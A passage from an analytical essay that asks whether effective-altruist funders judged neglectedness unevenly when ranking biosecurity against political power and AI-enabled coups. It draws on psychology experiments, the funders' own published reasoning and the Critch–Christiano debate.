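Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, found similar behaviour when people chose between candidates. In one experiment, one candidate had more education and the other had more experience, and the researchers decided at random which one was the man. Most participants chose the man. They usually cited education as the reason, but when the woman was better educated, they cited experience instead. The six studies covered gender and race in hiring and college admissions. People who made such choices also remembered the criteria less well afterwards, which suggests that they had persuaded themselves.

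Someone who already preferred biosecurity to politics could argue in the same way, by pointing out that biosecurity has few foundations and politics has many scholars. But the evidence that people do this is weaker than it was in 2005. Uhlmann and new colleagues repeated the police chief experiment in a larger study published in 2020, adding material from a later experiment he had run with Cohen. On average, the applicant's gender did not change what participants thought the job required. Male evaluators slightly favoured the woman, by about an eighth of a standard deviation, and female evaluators had no consistent preference. Of 194 researchers who forecast the results, 184 had expected the men to discriminate against women.

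In the replication, participants who thought of themselves as highly objective did adjust the criteria, but in the woman's favour. Some participants may have guessed what the study was about and tried not to look sexist. Norton and colleagues' experiments do not appear to have a published replication.

The replication also did not retest the effect of committing to criteria in advance. A large 2019 experiment supports that effect in a different setting, judgments of research on childcare. Participants read about studies that used different methods to compare day care with care at home. They rejected the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs, unless they had chosen beforehand which method was better.

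A later analysis of the same data found that participants favoured evidence for what they already believed, even when they hoped it was false. Parents who used day care but thought home care was better for children still preferred the evidence for home care. A grantmaker who expects little from political work could likewise apply a stricter standard when counting the scholars who work on it, even without wanting to exclude it.

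### From individuals to organisations

These results apply only loosely to funders. A psychologist can assign the same résumé to a man and a woman, but biosecurity and political science have different histories, so some of the difference in how funders treat them may reflect a real difference between the fields. Funders also have months to decide, written criteria, and several reviewers who might notice a shifting standard.

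Written criteria may protect against bias less than they appear to. In a paper on merit-based pay, Castilla and Benard (2010) cite theorists who have long argued that organisations adopt formal practices partly for symbolic reasons, so the practices don't always achieve their stated purpose. Castilla and Benard call it an open question whether inequality persists in spite of efforts to reward merit or because of them. A scoring table for neglectedness could similarly make a decision look more rigorous than it was, especially if the author is free to choose the counting rule.

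Having several reviewers helps only if they don't all share the same assumptions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field where funders and researchers share offices, friends and sometimes homes, and where a few ideas can dominate everyone's priorities. (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI, so the criticism is not in its financial interest.) METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for example, has hired people who previously worked at Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours.

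Transformer also reports a more direct example of an uneven standard, from a former OpenAI researcher who said that in the company's publication reviews, claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. This is one person's account of one company, but it illustrates how an organisation can apply different standards to different conclusions.

The experiments give funders a reason to commit to a counting rule early. They don't measure how often funders shift their criteria, so anyone who suspects a particular funder of doing so has to examine its decisions.

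### Swapping the names of the fields

One way to test an argument is to apply it to another field. Applied to biosecurity, 80,000 Hours' remark about democracy would be that virologists, health officials and others already work hard to prevent pandemics, and that it isn't clear how to improve on this. GiveWell believed almost exactly that in January 2014 and kept investigating, so the remark gives no reason to treat the fields differently.

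The argument that a large field neglects its worst cases also works for politics, and 80,000 Hours has used it there.

Some arguments might not hold when applied to another field, and those could justify treating the fields differently. Berger's 2014 case for biosecurity depended on few foundations funding it. That argument applies to political power only if few foundations funded work on it too, which could be checked in grant records. Zabel and Muehlhauser's evidence for cybersecurity was that Open Philanthropy had tried for sixteen months to hire an expert and failed. If a funder advertised for a political scientist to study AI-enabled coups and strong candidates applied within weeks, that argument would not apply to political power.

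Swapping names can show that an argument is missing a premise, but not whether the author had one in mind. The remark about democracy comes from a short page that 80,000 Hours labels exploratory, and its staff might have given a better reason if asked.

### Changing the count

If neglectedness decides a verdict, a large enough change in the resources counted should change the verdict. The change has to be large because a tenfold increase in resources lowers a field's score on 80,000 Hours' scale by only two points.

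The number of people in the field did not determine how 80,000 Hours ranked either democracy or stable totalitarianism. The organization never published a count of political scientists, so no new figure could have contradicted its remark about them. Democracy's ranking later fell while the remark stayed the same. Stable totalitarianism is a clearer case, because 80,000 Hours knew of nobody who worked only on that problem and still ranked it lower because it considered the problem unlikely.

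Counts of philanthropic money did affect some early decisions. Musk's $10 million for AI research made GiveWell's staff unsure whether that area was still uncrowded. The effect is harder to see in biosecurity, where Open Philanthropy kept making grants as philanthropic funding grew. Effective altruists probably gave most of the philanthropic money aimed at the worst biological risks, so a funder that excludes its own grants and those of its allies would count a much smaller increase. Open Philanthropy's continued support therefore does not show that it ignored how much philanthropic money the area received.

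Funders could make this check stricter by deciding how many researchers would make a field too crowded before anyone counts them. Suppose a funder sets the limit at 500 political scientists doing relevant work, and a survey finds 50. If the funder then turns down the field over a new objection, crowding was probably not its main reason.

### Whether the criterion came first

Committing to criteria early removed the bias in Uhlmann and Cohen's experiment, so it matters whether an organisation chose its counting rule before it knew which field would benefit. Berger came closest to doing this in June 2014, when he judged all the risks he discussed by their philanthropic funding, about nine months before biosecurity became Open Philanthropy's top priority. However, GiveWell had published government and foundation funding totals for biosecurity in January 2014, so Berger could already tell how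 each rule would affect biosecurity's score.

It is harder to show that relevance weights came before the verdicts. In a single profile, Lewis estimated how much biosecurity spending was useful and called the worst biological risks somewhat neglected. Hadshar likewise used one profile to exclude people who work on power in general and to call extreme power concentration neglected, and she had already co-written a paper on AI-enabled coups. Both may have settled on a rule first, but readers can't verify that. This doubt applies equally to the judgment that favours political power and the one that favours biosecurity.

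When OpenAI updated its framework, it announced its criteria for tracking risks along with its decision to stop tracking persuasion, so an outsider can't tell whether the criteria led to the decision.

Coefficient Giving changed its criterion after entering biosecurity. The newer wording counts government and business money, which makes biosecurity look more crowded, so the funder probably didn't choose it to defend its existing programme. But over the past decade it has also increased the weight it gives to importance, which makes it easier to justify staying in a crowded field.

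### What changed when the rankings changed

When an organisation changes its ranking of problems, what it had just learned is another clue. If a problem rose because of neglectedness, someone should have recently found that it receives fewer resources than people thought. If it rose because of importance, there should be a new argument or estimate about how likely or how bad it is.

80,000 Hours probably added its headcount for extreme power concentration at about the same time as it gave the problem its top rating in 2025, but the headcount did not replace a higher figure in the earlier profile. The bigger change was the argument for taking AI-enabled coups seriously, which Davidson and colleagues had published that April. New views of likelihood and scale therefore explain the higher rating better than the headcount does, though the headcount could have strengthened the case once 80,000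 Hours took the risk seriously.

Likelihood and scale also mattered in the other cases. GiveWell's staff made biosecurity their top priority when their spending figures for the field were already over a year old, and they described it as perhaps the most threatening risk on their list. 80,000 Hours placed stable totalitarianism further down its list because it estimated the probability to be low. In these cases, the organisations gave importance heavy weight for political and biological risks alike.

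Democracy is the exception, because 80,000 Hours lowered its label without giving a new count or a new estimate of the stakes to explain the change. Dated drafts or scores from before and after the change would show what the staff at 80,000 Hours were thinking.

### Rival explanations

Different people wrote these judgments at different times. GiveWell's staff assessed biosecurity in 2014 and 2015, and Hadshar assessed power concentration ten years later. Dates can't explain all the differences, though, because Lewis's biosecurity profile and the forum post with the remark about political scientists both came from 80,000 Hours in 2020. Those two differ more in depth. Lewis was a specialist writing a long profile, while democracy was one entry in a list of brief suggestions. Someone who looks at a field briefly may notice only how many people work there, and is more likely than a specialist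 to miss what the field leaves out.

The asymmetry could also have arisen from existing programmes. AI-enabled bioweapons were easy to add to a biosecurity programme that already had staff, contacts and grantees. The same may be true of cybersecurity, since Open Philanthropy first looked for a security expert to help organisations it was already funding. Those grantees had no comparable need for a political scientist. Convenience is a legitimate reason to fund a project, but it isn't evidence about whether political power is neglected.

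Staff expertise explains less, because when GiveWell and Open Philanthropy lacked specialists in biosecurity and information security, they tried to hire some. They could have responded to a lack of political scientists in the same way.

Discomfort with politics is harder to dismiss. Koehler warned that it is easy to do bad political work, and a critic claimed that the Centre for Effective Altruism had kept talks on democracy out of a conference in 2026. If fewer people worked on voting reform than on audits of AI models, a funder who cared only about crowding would choose voting reform, while one who was uncomfortable with politics would probably still choose the audits. Comparing a funder's decisions on such proposals would help separate the two motives, but would require access to rejected applications.

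On the published evidence, the existing biosecurity programme and the shallow assessment of democracy explain most of the asymmetry. Both could have arisen without anyone using neglectedness as an excuse. Discomfort may also have contributed, particularly by making people less willing to investigate politics.

### Critics who say the community overlooked power

The most detailed case that discomfort played a part is Critch's *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* (2021), a post on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationality community, which overlaps heavily with effective altruism. Critch, an AI researcher, thought that both communities had become systematically biased against thinking about power. He was especially concerned with situations in which many AI systems serve many people with different interests. He labelled his claims according to the strength of the evidence:

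| Claim | Critch's label |
|---|---|
| Influential figures avoided discussing whose values AI would serve, so as not to provoke companies and states into competing for control | Based on "somewhat-publicly verifiable facts" |
| Questions about who would control AI used to distract people from the danger of extinction, so he and others learned to resist such questions | Personal experience |
| An essay called "Politics is the Mind-Killer" may have led readers to avoid thinking about politics | Observation and speculation |
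| At least five people he respects find it hard to think about topics on which their friends or colleagues disagree with them | Personal experience |
| The Machine Intelligence Research Institute began with the simple case of one AI serving one person, and its supporters may have defended that approach for too long | The first part publicly verifiable, the second speculation |

To support his claim about the essay, Critch counted 32 LessWrong posts that cited it, each rated at least 32. This shows that the essay was influential, but people can cite an essay without following it, and this one explicitly did not ask readers to be apolitical. His evidence about the early silence is stronger because it includes his admission that he sometimes took part. The stated purpose of that silence was to prevent a race for control of AI, and 80,000 Hours raises much the same worry about backfire today.

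Critch doesn't mention neglectedness or the number of political scientists in any of his explanations. If he is right, people avoided the subject for other reasons, and a remark about crowding may have been an afterthought. He does describe one habit that resembles the remark about democracy. In his experience, people tend to ignore a problem until a solution seems plausible, and may even decide that the problem isn't real. By contrast, 80,000 Hours rated extreme power concentration highly even though it had few interventions to recommend.

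Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, disputed part of the diagnosis in a reply to Critch's post. He distinguished thinking about how conflict affects goals everyone shares from trying to shift the balance of power. He thought the community did a lot of thinking about conflict, roughly estimating that 10–20% of its work concerned situations with several AI systems or competing interests, compared with less than 2% of the papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading AI conference. He agreed that it did less to shift the balance of power, and said he had deliberately chosen to look for outcomes that benefit everyone.

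Critch replied that the average AI researcher was the wrong comparison. He thought the community was much less skilled than the people who shape the future by shifting power, and that it tended to disdain their skills. He offered no measurements to support this, and Christiano's percentages were guesses. Still, their exchange suggests that part of the avoidance was a considered choice. Christiano's reason is a good one for staying out of contests between parties, but almost everyone would benefit from preventing a takeover by any small group, so his reason doesn't apply there.

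Later critics offered less evidence about how anyone set priorities. A 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the unaccountable power of a few AI companies was the root of both everyday and catastrophic harms from AI. It cited Google firing members of its ethics team and Microsoft firing a whole team. These are examples of the companies' conduct, and the essay's author claimed no expertise in AI governance. But the essay does show that some effective altruists were calling for more attention to power two years before 80,000 Hours changed its ranking.

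A 2024 post on the same forum, about the state of work on catastrophic risks, called it plausible that the community focused too much on misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and too little on misuse or concentration of power. This was a cautious opinion, not a measurement. It supports the charge that the community gave power too little attention, but not that it favoured biosecurity and cybersecurity over power, because the post grouped concentration of power with misuse, which includes AI-enabled bioweapons and cyberattacks.

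### Whether the 2025 re-ranking was a correction

A defender of 80,000 Hours can answer these critics by pointing out that in 2025 it gave extreme power concentration its highest rating, and did not count the many people who work on power in general as a reason to think the problem less neglected. If its staff had been using political scientists as an excuse to avoid the subject, they could have done so again. The rating also came within months of the first detailed paper on AI-enabled coups, which suggests that they had been waiting for a good argument.

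This change is strong evidence against a lasting bias at 80,000 Hours. It is weaker evidence about earlier years, because people can correct a biased judgment as well as an uninformed one. The Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman report and Dafoe's research agenda had already described how AI could entrench a regime, so 80,000 Hours had some reason to look more closely before 2025. The change may also have resulted more from the arrival of Hadshar, a committed specialist, than from a general review of how the organisation counts existing work.

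A correction can also go too far, as it may have when evaluators in the 2020 replication favoured the female applicant. There is no evidence that 80,000 Hours overcorrected, but giving the older political work no weight is as hard to justify as giving it full weight. The re-ranking also left the original judgment in place, since 80,000 Hours' page on democracy still includes the remark about political scientists.
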